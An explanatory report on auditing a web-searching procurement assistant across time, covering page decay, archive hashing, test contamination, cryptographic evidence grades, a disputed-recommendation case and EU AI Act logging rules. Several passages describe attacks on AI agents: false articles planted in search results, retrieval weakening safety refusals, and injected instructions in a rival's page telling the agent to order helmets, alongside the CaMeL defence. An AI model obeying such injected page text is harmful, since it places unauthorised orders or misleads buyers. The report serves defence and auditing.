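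The sites are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same effect. An auditor who builds such a site can publish a hash of the generating program and a commitment to its random seed, and later let others rebuild every product and price. The site should restart from that seed before each task. The assistant can then place orders that reduce the site's stock without causing any real shipments.

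A simulated site can also log exactly what the agent did. Chung and colleagues disabled Google search and links to other websites, then tested six agents. Anthropic's agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 85.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI's, running GPT-5.4, completed 82.7%. According to the logs, Anthropic's agent found the right item in 91.0% of tasks and completed 93.7% of those, so it failed slightly more tasks while looking for the item than after finding it.

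Real sites get redesigned, and an agent that handles one layout may struggle with the next. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) uses an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each built in six versions modelled on different periods of web design. The articles and products stay the same, while the layout and the steps needed for a task change. For example, an older version might have its search box at the bottom of the page, and a modern one might show pop-up advertisements. Each of the 231 goals is repeated in all six versions, giving 1,386 tasks.

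Agents that relied on screenshots were vulnerable to these changes. Agents that read the page's text became brittle after training on a single version. Another training method used examples from several versions and also taught the agents to plan and take notes. It raised the success rate of the small model Qwen-3 4B from 20.4% to 37.7%, and that of Llama-3.1 8B from 0.7% to 27.0%. Larger models may cope better with a redesign, but an auditor must test them on more than one version to find out.

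Simulated sites offer the most control, but they contain only what their designers thought to include. A real supplier's site may log the assistant out halfway through an order or change the price after the assistant enters a delivery address. The auditor can add such behaviour to the simulation once it appears in the deployed assistant's transcripts.

### Adding new pages without losing the old test

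Updating a frozen test makes it more realistic, but its scores can no longer be compared with earlier ones. To get both realism and comparability, the auditor can keep the March corpus unchanged and build a second one in June with new pages and questions. If the assistant scored 78% on the March corpus in March but scores 70% on it in June, and repeated runs rule out chance, something in the operator's system has changed, perhaps the prompt or a tool, since the pages and the ranking are the same.

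If the assistant still scores 78% on the March corpus but only 70% on the June one, the new questions may be harder or the new pages more confusing. To check whether the assistant has got worse at such material, the auditor can run the archived March version of the system on the June corpus. If that version also scores about 70%, the operator's changes did not cause the drop.

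## Why an audit on the open web cannot be repeated in full

A frozen test can show in June whether the operator has made the assistant worse, but buyers get answers drawn from the live web. Suppose the auditor also ran 600 questions with live search in March, and the assistant gave seriously wrong advice on three of them, or 0.5%. In June the auditor can repeat only some parts of that audit exactly.

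Liu, Li and Tan (2026) draw this distinction for their own results in *LongSearchEval*. They ran 16 models on 100 web research tasks, saved all 1,600 runs, and had a language model grade each answer against the pages it cited. Someone with the saved records can recalculate the scores, run the grader again, or have the grader revisit the cited pages. A full re-audit also requires running the assistant again, which the table includes as a fourth row.

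| What the auditor repeats | What it requires | What can differ from March |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating the scores | The saved verdicts | Nothing |
| Grading the saved answers | The answers, the saved page texts and a grader | The grading model |
| Checking the cited pages | The web addresses | The grading model and the pages |
| Running the assistant | The assistant, its tools and the live web | All of these, plus the search results and the assistant's choices |

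Cited pages can fail to load even during the original audit. The grader used by Liu and colleagues could not check 3.6% to 11.0% of the items in the answers, depending on the model, because none of the cited pages would load. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model with the most unchecked items, scored 38.5 out of 100, but would have scored 50.2 if all those items were correct. A re-audit on a day when the pages loaded could therefore raise its score by more than 11 points without any change in its answers.

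### Pages that disappear or change

According to Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024), a quarter of nearly a million sampled web pages from 2013 to 2023 no longer existed in October 2023. The share was 38% for pages from 2013 and about a fifth for pages from 2021. In most cases the rest of the site still worked. Pew also followed nearly five million posts on Twitter for up to three months, and 18% disappeared. About 6% disappeared and later came back, so a page that fails to load in June may be available again in July.

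*Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) puts the turnover of web addresses on German university sites at about 27% a year, based on crawls from 2013 to 2021. If supplier pages vanished at that rate, independently of each other, 7.6% would be gone after three months. An assistant that read 20 pages for one question in March would find all 20 in June with a probability of

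(0.73^0.25)^20 = 0.73^5 ≈ 0.21

or 21%. Pages on one site often disappear together, so the real figure would probably be higher.

These counts leave out content drift, where a page still exists but its content has changed. *Scholarly Context Adrift* (Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2016) examined web references in science articles from 1997 to 2012 and found that three out of four led to changed content. An earlier study, summarised in *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (2026), found the same for about half of the references in doctoral theses.

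A page may change and still support the claim that cites it. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, therefore took 6,156 claims from a 2023 dataset, each with a cited page and a saved passage from it, and downloaded the pages again in October 2026. The link was dead for 11.0% of the claims, and the download failed for another 36.4% for other reasons, such as a site refusing the request. The server returned 200, the code for success, for the remaining 52.6%, but many of these responses contained a bot check, an error message or an empty page frame. Only 40.5% of the claims had a usable page.

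Among usable pages whose saved passage had supported the claim, 5.8% no longer supported it. The figure would have been 21.9% if Zhang had counted every page that returned a success code as usable. An auditor who makes this mistake could mistake a bot check for the rival's page and conclude that the assistant invented the price of $17.90.

Simple checks catch most unusable responses. Zhang flagged a response if it had fewer than 930 characters, redirected to the site's home page, or resembled the site's response to a made-up address. These checks caught 86% of the unusable responses in a reviewed sample and wrongly flagged about 6% of the usable ones. Language models did most of the labelling and all downloads came from one location, so the percentages may differ in another auditor's setup.

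### Archived pages whose hashes keep changing

An auditor who didn't save the March pages may find copies in a public web archive, but hashes may not confirm that the copies are unchanged, because the same archived page can give different hashes when downloaded at different times. In *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*, Aturban, Klein and colleagues (2023) downloaded 16,627 archived pages from 17 archives 39 times each over 442 days, and hashed each page together with its images and other embedded files. They got more than one hash for 88.45% of the pages, and about one in six of those pages gave a different hash every time.

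Many of the causes were harmless. One archived government page showed one of three header images at random each time it loaded. Another archive used an outside service that hid email addresses, which altered the text on every download. Archives also rewrite links so that images load from the archive, and the copy that loads can change as the archive adds or loses copies.

Other causes matter more to an auditor. A request for a home page saved in August 2008 returned that copy in November 2017, but a month later the same request led to a 2009 copy with different content. In another case, Aturban and colleagues changed an archived page by checking it. Their request prompted the Internet Archive to fetch a missing image from the live web, and the page was different the next day.

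A mismatched hash doesn't prove tampering. Public archives keep the original captures in files that an outsider could hash reliably, but they generally don't offer these files for download. To have a stable hash later, the auditor has to save the pages during the original audit. A public archive can still help confirm a specific fact, such as a price, if it saved the page on the right day.

### Visitors who receive different pages

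The operator and the auditor can also receive different pages on the same day. Zhang requested 7,293 pages with both a simple download program and an automated browser that runs the scripts on each page. Both identified themselves as the same desktop browser and connected from the same place. Sites refused the simple program for 21.5% of pages but returned a success code to the browser for 43.5% of those. Where the browser received the main content, the simple program's download was unusable for 11.4% of pages. The reverse happened for 6.5% of pages.

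To repeat in June a visit that an assistant made in March, an auditor should fetch the pages using the assistant's software and network. Even then, the site may respond differently because it has tightened its bot protection or recognises a returning visitor. Prices may also depend on the visitor's country or account. If the March record lacks these details, the auditor can't recreate the visit.

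Access problems can also distort a comparison between systems. In Zhang's data, some systems found their sources through Google and others in a fixed web collection. Usable pages were available for only about 33% of claims from the fixed-collection systems, compared with 45% to 47% of claims from those using Google. A re-audit that counted every unavailable page as a failure would partly measure which sites allow automated access.

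### Search services that change or close

An assistant might no longer find a page even if the page stayed the same. On 11 August 2025, Microsoft closed its Bing Search APIs, which let developers' programs query Bing and receive a list of results. It directed customers to an Azure service that supplies Bing results to a model and gives developers the finished answer with links, but not the raw results. An auditor who had tested an assistant with the old APIs in March 2025 could not have run the same search tool that September.

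Services that stay open can also give different results from day to day. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) reports substantial variation in the sites that AI search services cited. It compared hashes of the pages' readable text between daily samples to check whether edits to the sites could explain the variation. An auditor can do the same with saved pages. If the rival's page has the same text but dropped from second place to thirtieth, the auditor should look for the cause in the search service or in competing pages.

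A replay can return the results recorded in March, but the auditor cannot learn what the service would have returned in March for a query that the assistant first makes in June.

### Test answers that enter the web

Publishing an audit can make its questions unfit for reuse. If the March report includes the helmet question with its correct answer, the assistant may find the report in June, copy the answer, and pass a question it might otherwise have failed.

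Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. They found that search agents taking three widely used tests retrieved copies of the tests, with answers, for about 3% of questions. The copies came from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. Blocking the site lowered accuracy on those questions by about 15%. That changes the overall score by less than half a percentage point, but the effect could grow as more people copy and discuss a test. Further experiments suggested that answers also leaked from other sources.

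The auditor can keep the questions secret and publish only a commitment to them, but each live run still sends parts of the questions to a search company. Blocking sites known to hold the answers means the June assistant searches a different web from the one the March assistant searched. The auditor could write new questions, but the June score would then come from a different test.

### How retrieved text changes behaviour

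These changes matter because what an assistant reads can affect how it behaves. In tests by Ning and Li, a larger text collection changed some factual answers but hardly affected accuracy. Studies of safety and of misleading text have found larger effects.

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, asked 11 models more than 5,000 harmful questions, with and without passages retrieved from Wikipedia. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without the passages and to 9.2% with them. Some answers were unsafe even though the retrieved passages were harmless.

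In *Safety Devolution in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) compared models with no retrieval, with Wikipedia and with open web search. As access widened, the models refused fewer harmful requests and showed more bias. Neither accurate retrieval nor prompts meant to reduce the harm removed the effect. The results show that a safety test of a model without retrieval is weak evidence of how the same model will behave with it. They don't show how much a model's behaviour would change as the content of the web changes, for example between March and June.

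Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, came closer to that question by changing a single search result. They generated four artificial webs about invented companies, laws and events, with 15,476 articles on 77 sites in total. They kept the 587 questions that GPT-5 could not answer from memory. Each model answered every question ten times with ordinary search results, then ten times with one false but plausible article at the top of the first results. The true articles remained available, and the model could make up to 100 rounds of tool calls.

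| Model | Correct with ordinary results | Correct with one false article placed first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The models barely searched more when they encountered the false article. GPT-5 averaged 6.61 tool calls with it and 6.45 without it. The models also remained confident in their wrong answers, so a buyer could not have used stated confidence as a warning. People using the same search tool got 98% right with ordinary results and 93% with the false article, although this was a small sample from one of the four webs.

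These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may resist better. Shah and Ozgur used a basic prompt, whereas an operator could require the assistant to confirm each claim in several independent sources. They tested the false article only in the first position, so its effect lower down is unknown. Still, the experiment shows a model can lose most of its accuracy because of one new page, even when its weights and nearly everything it can search stay the same.

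### How far the March failure rate carries over

Mathematics gives a limit on how much the failure rate can rise when only the inputs change. Let x stand for a buyer's question together with everything the web would return to the assistant during the run. Let f(x) be the probability that the assistant fails on x, which lies between 0 and 1. If the model, prompt and tool software stay the same, so does f. In March the inputs follow a distribution P, and in June they follow a distribution Q. The failure rates are

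p_March = Σ P(x) f(x)  and  p_June = Σ Q(x) f(x)

Subtracting one from the other gives

p_June − p_March = Σ (Q(x) − P(x)) f(x) ≤ Σ max(Q(x) − P(x), 0) = d(P, Q)

The inequality holds because leaving out the negative terms can only increase the sum, and f(x) is never more than 1. The quantity d(P, Q) is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if no input can occur under both. The June rate is therefore at most the March rate plus this distance. With a March rate of 0.5% and a distance of 0.1, the June rate is at most 10.5%.

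A simplified example shows that the rate can come close to this limit. Suppose there are only three possible inputs, each a kind of page:

| Page the assistant finds | Share in March | Share in June | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helmets in stock | 80% | 75% | 0.5% |
| Helmets out of stock | 20% | 15% | 0.5% |
| False discount | 0% | 10% | 100% |

Only the last share has grown, by 10 percentage points, so the distance is 0.1. The June failure rate is 0.9 · 0.5% + 10% = 10.45%. The auditor could not have foreseen this from the March results, because none of those runs included the false discount.

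A small change to the web can also produce a large distance. In the experiment by Shah and Ozgur, every run in the second condition began with a false article that never appeared in the first. The distance between the two conditions was therefore 1, even though nearly all the other articles were the same. At a distance of 1, the limit allows any failure rate up to 100%.

### Estimating the distance

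For the internal index, the auditor can set an upper limit on the distance by running the same 300 questions against the March and June snapshots and counting how many return different passages. If buyers still ask the same mix of questions, the distance is at most the share of questions whose passages differ. If 12 of the 300 differ, that share is 4%, though sampling error means it could plausibly be as high as 7%. The June failure rate would then be at most about 7.5%. The auditor can improve on this limit by testing the assistant on the 12 questions whose passages changed.

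This method fails on the open web because almost every page contains something new, such as a date or an advertisement. Nearly all the runs would differ, and the upper limit on the distance would be close to 1. The auditor could ignore details that seem irrelevant, but would then be guessing which details affect the model, and might miss a hidden instruction to the assistant.

Sampling more pages doesn't solve this. If a new kind of misleading page turns up in 0.1% of runs, 600 runs will miss it 55% of the time (0.999^600 ≈ 0.55). A sample taken in June can't include a page written in July, and a supplier who has read the audit report can write a page to exploit its findings. The March rate is uncertain too, since three failures in 600 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 1.5%.

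### Sampling, stress tests and approved sources

The auditor can measure the failure rate again every week by grading a random sample of the assistant's answers, rather than relying on the March result. If 598 answers contain no failures, the auditor can be 95% confident that the week's rate was below 0.5%. Liu and colleagues put the model fees for grading their 1,600 runs at about $1,131, or 71 cents each, so grading 598 answers would cost about $420. Running the assistant adds no cost because it has already produced the answers.

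An automatic grader isn't accurate enough to check the answers alone. When Liu and colleagues had a person review 946 items, the grader's verdict differed from the reviewer's on 5.5% of them, which is 11 times the failure rate in question. The grader also passed 21 of the 399 items that the reviewer judged incorrect. People should therefore check all the answers the grader flags and some of those it passes, which will probably cost much more than the model fees.

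Weekly sampling also covers only the week that has ended. If a misleading page appears on Tuesday and the auditor finds it on Friday, the assistant will have answered about 30,000 questions in between. If the page affected 1% of those answers, about 300 buyers will have received bad advice.

Another approach is to look for the inputs on which the assistant does worst. If the auditor knew that f(x) was at most 2% for every possible x, the failure rate could never exceed 2%, however the web changed. Tests with misleading pages in a frozen corpus can reveal weaknesses for the engineer to fix, but they cover only the tricks the auditor thought of, so they can't establish the 2% limit. They can also take many runs. Shah and Ozgur needed 70,440 to test six models with and without one type of false article in one position.

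The operator can also restrict the assistant to approved sources, such as 200 known suppliers. This keeps out pages from unknown sources and reduces the assistant's dependence on a search engine. If the suppliers deliver their catalogues as files, the auditor can compare March's catalogues with June's, as with the internal index. However, the restriction means buyers miss any cheaper offers from unlisted shops. A listed supplier can also publish a false price, so the operator still needs to watch for changes.

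### Guarantees that hold for any retrieved text

Some designs can rule out a particular failure for every possible page. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents one called CaMeL, which protects an agent against new instructions in the text it retrieves. CaMeL divides the work between two models. One sees the user's request but no retrieved text, and writes a short program that fixes which tools to call and in what order. The other extracts values from the retrieved text but can't call any tools.

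Separate software, the interpreter, runs the program. It tracks where each value came from and checks it against security rules before every tool call. Suppose a buyer asks the procurement assistant to compare helmet prices. The program searches for suppliers, has the second model extract each price, and reports the lowest. If the rival's page contains an instruction to order 400 helmets, the second model may read it, but the program has no step that places an order. For unauthorised orders, f(x) is 0 for every x, so the distance between March's web and June's no longer matters.

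The guarantee depends on the interpreter working correctly and on the operator writing suitable rules. On AgentDojo, a test of agents that handle untrusted text, CaMeL completed fewer tasks than an unprotected system (77% compared with 84%) and needed nearly three times as many tokens. It is also harder to write a program in advance for tasks in which the agent has to decide its next step from what it has just read.

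CaMeL doesn't make the retrieved information true. If the rival's page falsely lists helmets at $17.90, the second model will extract $17.90 and the assistant will recommend the rival. If the buyer had asked it to order from the cheapest supplier, the assistant could also place the order with the rival because of the false price. A security rule could limit orders to approved suppliers and to €10,000 each. This would cap the loss on any one order but would not ensure the best price.

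## Stating what the audit covers, and checking a disputed answer

An auditor who can't repeat the March tests in June can still publish what they found, as long as readers can see how strong the evidence was for each input. The auditor can show this by giving each input one of five grades.

| Grade | Evidence | What the auditor can state |
|---|---|---|
| Committed in advance | The operator published a commitment to the content before the question arrived | This text was in the collection we tested |
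| Proved at query time | A proof links this particular search result to the commitment | The published search procedure returned these passages |
| Witnessed on receipt | A notary, a hardware proxy or the source's own signature covers the response | This server sent this response at this time |
| Recorded by the operator only | The operator saved the response and published a hash of it | The operator has not changed its record since then |
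| Not recorded | None | We do not know what the model received |

One input may need two grades, one for its content and one for its selection. Suppose the operator committed to the internal index but can't prove its searches. The text of a contract clause then has the highest grade, but the claim that the clause ranked in the top eight rests on the operator's log. An auditor who reports only the content grade makes the whole retrieval step look secure.

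A grade may also hold for only some answers. Suppose a notary witnesses 98% of page visits and the rest fall back on an ordinary connection. If the assistant reads 20 pages per question and the gaps occur independently, the notary will have witnessed every page for only about 67% of answers (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). The auditor should therefore state whether a percentage refers to pages or answers.

### A sound statement and an overstated one

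For the procurement assistant, a sound statement might read:

> We tested the procurement assistant on 600 questions with live web search from 2 to 6 March 2026. It gave seriously wrong advice on three (0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1% to 1.5%). The operator committed to the model and to version 31 of the prompt and tools before it saw the questions. It also committed in advance to snapshots 207 to 211 of the internal documents. Internal search results were proved for 299 answers chosen at random, and a notary that we ran witnessed 98% of visits to supplier pages. Only the operator recorded the remaining internal search results and supplier page visits, all web search results and exchange rates, and the text given to the model. Nobody recorded the pages that the search engine left out. The failure rate describes that week, and we did not test pages written to mislead the assistant.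 This statement lapses on 30 June 2026, or earlier if the operator changes the model, prompt or tools.

An overstated version of the same findings might read:

> We have verified that the procurement assistant is 99.5% accurate. Cryptography secures every document and web page it uses, and its search results are proven correct. Buyers can rely on its answers, because nobody can change the model or its sources without detection.

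The first sentence of the overstated version presents one week's result as a lasting property of the assistant. It also omits the confidence interval and counts every answer that wasn't seriously wrong as accurate.

The word "secures" in the second sentence doesn't distinguish a page that a notary saw arrive from one that the operator could have invented before hashing it. "Proven correct" is wrong for most of the answers because the operator proved only 299 searches. Even those proofs show only that the operator followed the published procedure, which can miss the best passage.

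The last sentence is false for the web because the rival can rewrite its page at any time without breaking a commitment. The failure rate could then rise far above 0.5%.

The overstated version also has no end date. An auditor can define expiry more precisely by listing the changes that would invalidate each line. If the operator switches to another notary, for example, only the line on supplier pages needs to be checked again. A new embedding model affects which passages reach the assistant, so the auditor would have to measure the failure rate again.

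### A supplier disputes a recommendation

In June, the company's helmet supplier complains about losing an order. On Monday 9 March, the week after the audit, the assistant told a buyer that 400 helmets would cost €6,444 from the rival and €6,660 under the contract. It added that company policy allowed the purchase, so the buyer ordered from the rival. The rival's page now shows $19.20, and the supplier suspects that the operator invented the lower price or hid a policy that would have protected the contract.

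The assistant relied on the rival's page showing a price of $17.90, an exchange rate of 0.90 and a policy passage from the internal index. Under the policy, buyers may go outside a contract if doing so saves the company at least €200. The auditor makes eight checks.

| Check | A pass shows | A failure shows | What still rests on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The buyer's copy of the run's final hash against the operator's record | The operator has not edited the record since it answered | The operator edited the record or sent the buyer a different hash | The entries were true when the operator wrote them |
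| 2. The snapshot's root against the public log | The operator's record names the current index | The operator used an old or private index | The witnesses who sign the roots |
| 3. An inclusion proof for the policy passage | The passage was in the snapshot, word for word | The snapshot did not contain this text | The people who wrote and filed the policy |
| 4. A proof of the search | The published procedure returned these eight passages | The operator searched differently or won't prove that it didn't | The logged query is the one the assistant used |
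| 5. The returned passages against the model's prompt | The recorded prompt contains the passages in full | The software cut, dropped or changed something | The operator's record of the prompt |
| 6. The notary's attestation for the rival's page | The rival's server sent the price of $17.90 | The operator has no valid outside evidence of the price | The notary |
| 7. The exchange rate against its published hash | The operator has not changed the rate since that morning | The operator changed the record | The operator recorded the real response |
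| 8. A replay of the model's last step | The model gives the same advice from the recorded prompt | The advice varies by chance, or the record is wrong | The recorded model is the one that ran |

The first two checks pass. The buyer's software kept the final hash that came with the answer, and that hash matches the record of run 48213. The record lists snapshot 214, which was the current snapshot that Monday according to the public log.

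The policy passage passes the third check, so the operator did not write it after the complaint. But the legal department might have withdrawn the policy the previous Friday without updating the file, and no hash would reveal that. The auditor asks the department and learns that the policy was in force.

For the fourth check, the auditor recomputes the query's embedding from the logged query, because the proof system of Qiu and colleagues takes the embedding as given. The proof then confirms the eight results, with the policy in third place. The application defines what each result, or "payload", contains, so if the operator chose to return passage numbers, the proof establishes only those numbers. The auditor then needs the inclusion proofs from the third check to connect the numbers to the text.

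### Between the search result and the prompt

The proof from Qiu and colleagues covers only the list that the search returns, so the auditor should keep checking the policy even though it has passed every test so far. Other software then builds the prompt, and it may shorten, reorder or summarise passages, or drop some to save space. An operator who wanted to hide a policy could run the search correctly, prove it, and remove the passage containing the policy before the model read it.

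The fifth check fails. The passage in the index is 100 words long, but the recorded prompt contains only the first 60. The missing words include the sentence "Safety equipment must always come from the contract supplier." The model never received this exception, so the assistant told the buyer that policy allowed the purchase.

The auditor then checks whether someone cut the passage to influence this order. The operator committed to version 31 of the prompt-building software before the audit, and that version shortens every passage to 60 words. The auditor runs it on the eight returned passages and reproduces the recorded prompt exactly. The cut therefore follows from a general rule that predates the order, so deliberate interference with this one answer is unlikely.

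This match doesn't prove that the model received the recorded prompt, because the operator could have sent it a different one. But this record shows that the operator's own software caused the error, and an operator is unlikely to forge evidence against itself. The auditor would have had less reason to believe a record that cleared the operator.

The operator can provide stronger evidence in future. If another company hosts the model, a notary can witness the request that carries the prompt. If the operator runs the model itself, it can build the prompt and run the model inside one trusted execution environment, which signs hashes of the returned passages, the prompt and the answer. A zero-knowledge proof of the model's computation could also include a commitment to the prompt. The auditor would still have to compare that prompt with the search results, because the proof would verify even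 if the prompt were wrong.

### The changed page and the exchange rate

The rival's current price of $19.20 doesn't contradict a price of $17.90 in March. The auditor checks the notary's signature, the site's name, the time and the position of the price on the page. The notary's log contains one session for this question, so the operator did not keep reloading the page until a convenient price appeared. The price is also within the first 8,000 characters, which the record lists as the text given to the model.

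The auditor ran the notary, so the supplier has to trust the auditor on this point. If the operator had used an ordinary connection, the auditor could report only that the record contained $17.90, which would not answer the accusation.

The evidence for the exchange rate is weaker because only the operator recorded it. The auditor can work out how much this matters. The rival's price is $0.60 lower per helmet, or $240 for the order, so the saving in euros is 240 times the exchange rate. It reaches the policy's threshold when

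240 · r ≥ 200, or r ≥ 0.833

The result would change only if the recorded rate of 0.90 were more than 7% too high. An error that large would be obvious next to any published rate for the day, so the auditor looks one up and accepts the record.

The page price has much less room for error. At $17.95 instead of $17.90, the saving would have been €198, and the policy would not have allowed the purchase. An operator with a limited budget for notaries can use this calculation to decide which inputs need a witness.

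Finally, the auditor replays the step in which the model wrote its recommendation, 20 times with the recorded prompt and 20 times with the full policy passage, using a different random seed each time. If the model recommends the rival in 19 of the first 20 runs and in none of the second 20, the missing sentence is a far better explanation for the bad advice than chance.

The order should have gone to the supplier, though not for the reason it gave. The auditor can report that the rival's price was genuine and the search was correct, and recommend that the operator stop cutting policy passages short. Other answers given since version 31 came into use may contain the same error, so the operator should search its records for policy passages of more than 60 words.

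### What EU law requires an operator to log

The operator could settle this dispute because it had kept the page, the passages and the prompt. The EU's AI Act does not clearly require any operator to keep them. Its main record-keeping duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including those that screen job applicants. Annex III does not list helmet purchasing as a high-risk use, so these duties would probably not cover the procurement assistant.

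They could cover a similar assistant in a personnel department. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a tool on it that ranks job applicants. By changing the system's purpose, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Under the Act, a provider develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, while a deployer uses it. A company that builds an assistant for its own staff can be both provider and deployer.

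Article 12 requires high-risk systems to allow "the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, logging must make it possible to record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its release, and monitoring its operation by the deployer. The article doesn't mention retrieved documents, web pages or prompts.

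The article is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Logs for these systems must record the time of each use, which reference database was checked, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. They still don't have to include input data that produced no match, or a copy of the database.

The Act defines input data as data "provided to or directly acquired by" a system, on the basis of which it produces an output. This definition seems to fit a retrieved passage or web page, yet the lawmakers required logs to contain input data only for biometric matches. For other high-risk systems, the most natural reading is therefore that the operator must log events but not the full text behind them.

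A regulator could still argue that an event log is inadequate if nobody can identify a risk from it. For example, a log might show that an assistant retrieved passage 61,204 and then rejected an applicant. If that passage contained an unlawful hiring rule, someone could use the number to find the rule only while the text was still recoverable. Keeping the snapshot would solve this for internal documents, but not for web pages.

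### Keeping the logs for six months

Providers (under Article 19) and deployers (under Article 26) must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu and the European Commission's *Article 26*. That period must be at least six months unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise.

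The minimum retention period would have covered a complaint in June about an answer in March, but a complaint in October could come too late. The duty also applies only to logs the company controls, so the company doesn't have to obtain a search provider's internal records. If the system logged only that it opened the rival's page at 10:42, the company would have no evidence of the price, however long it kept the log.

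Article 26 also requires deployers to ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, to the extent that they control it. A company controls its internal index and may control the list of sites that the assistant can open, but it doesn't control the text of someone else's web page.

### When a new source counts as a change to the system

Before releasing a high-risk system, a provider must show through a conformity assessment that it meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose.

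An edit to a rival's web page changes the system's input, but it can hardly be called a change to the system. An assistant's behaviour can therefore change a lot without triggering a new assessment. Schnurr describes a similar problem in a hospital, where one system's risk scores feed into another system that monitors for complications. An approved update to the first system can make the second less accurate, even though nobody has changed the second system and neither has undergone a substantial modification.

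The operator's own changes are harder to classify. In one of Schnurr's examples, a company takes a system that ranks outside job applicants, adds performance reviews, attendance data and video analysis, and uses it to judge employees for promotion. These changes are likely to be a substantial modification if the first assessment didn't anticipate them. Schnurr is less sure about routine retraining on newer data of the same kind and about replacing the underlying model with a newer version.

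The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance and so require a new assessment. By analogy, connecting the assistant to employees' medical records would probably need a new assessment, while adding last night's contracts to an index looks like routine maintenance. A new embedding model, which changes the search results but not the documents, falls somewhere in between.

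Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release, if the provider specified the changes in advance and documented them in the first assessment. It isn't obvious that this covers index updates, because replacing documents doesn't retrain the model. The definition of substantial modification is simpler to rely on, since it excludes changes foreseen in the first assessment. A provider should therefore describe the planned index updates, permitted sources and tests for each update in that assessment. Schnurr notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the assessment's scope, which affects who must reassess later changes.

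### The new dates and the 2026 amendments

The duties in Articles 12, 19 and 26 do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July that amends the AI Act, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment. For AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. The new dates don't cover Article 43, but it relies on the postponed requirements, so a reassessment would have little to test before those requirements apply.

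Systems already in use before these dates may not have to follow the rules until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A company that releases its recruitment assistant in 2027 could therefore have no logging duty under the Act for years, depending on whether its index and tool updates count as significant design changes.

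The 2026 regulation leaves the wording of Articles 3(23), 12, 19, 26 and 43(4) unchanged, so it adds no duty to keep retrieved text. It mentions agentic AI in a list of codes that describe which systems an assessment body is qualified to examine. Guidance from the European Commission may fill some of the gap. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027. Schnurr reports that the Commission's guidelines on substantial modification were still in preparation in June 2026.

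Another amended provision could help operators obtain evidence from their suppliers. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its tools or services to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The 2026 regulation adds fines for breaches. The provider of a recruitment assistant could use this agreement to ask a search company for permission to store results, or a data service for signed responses. The duty doesn't cover free and open-source tools other than general-purpose models, and it probably doesn't cover the owner of a website that the assistant only reads.
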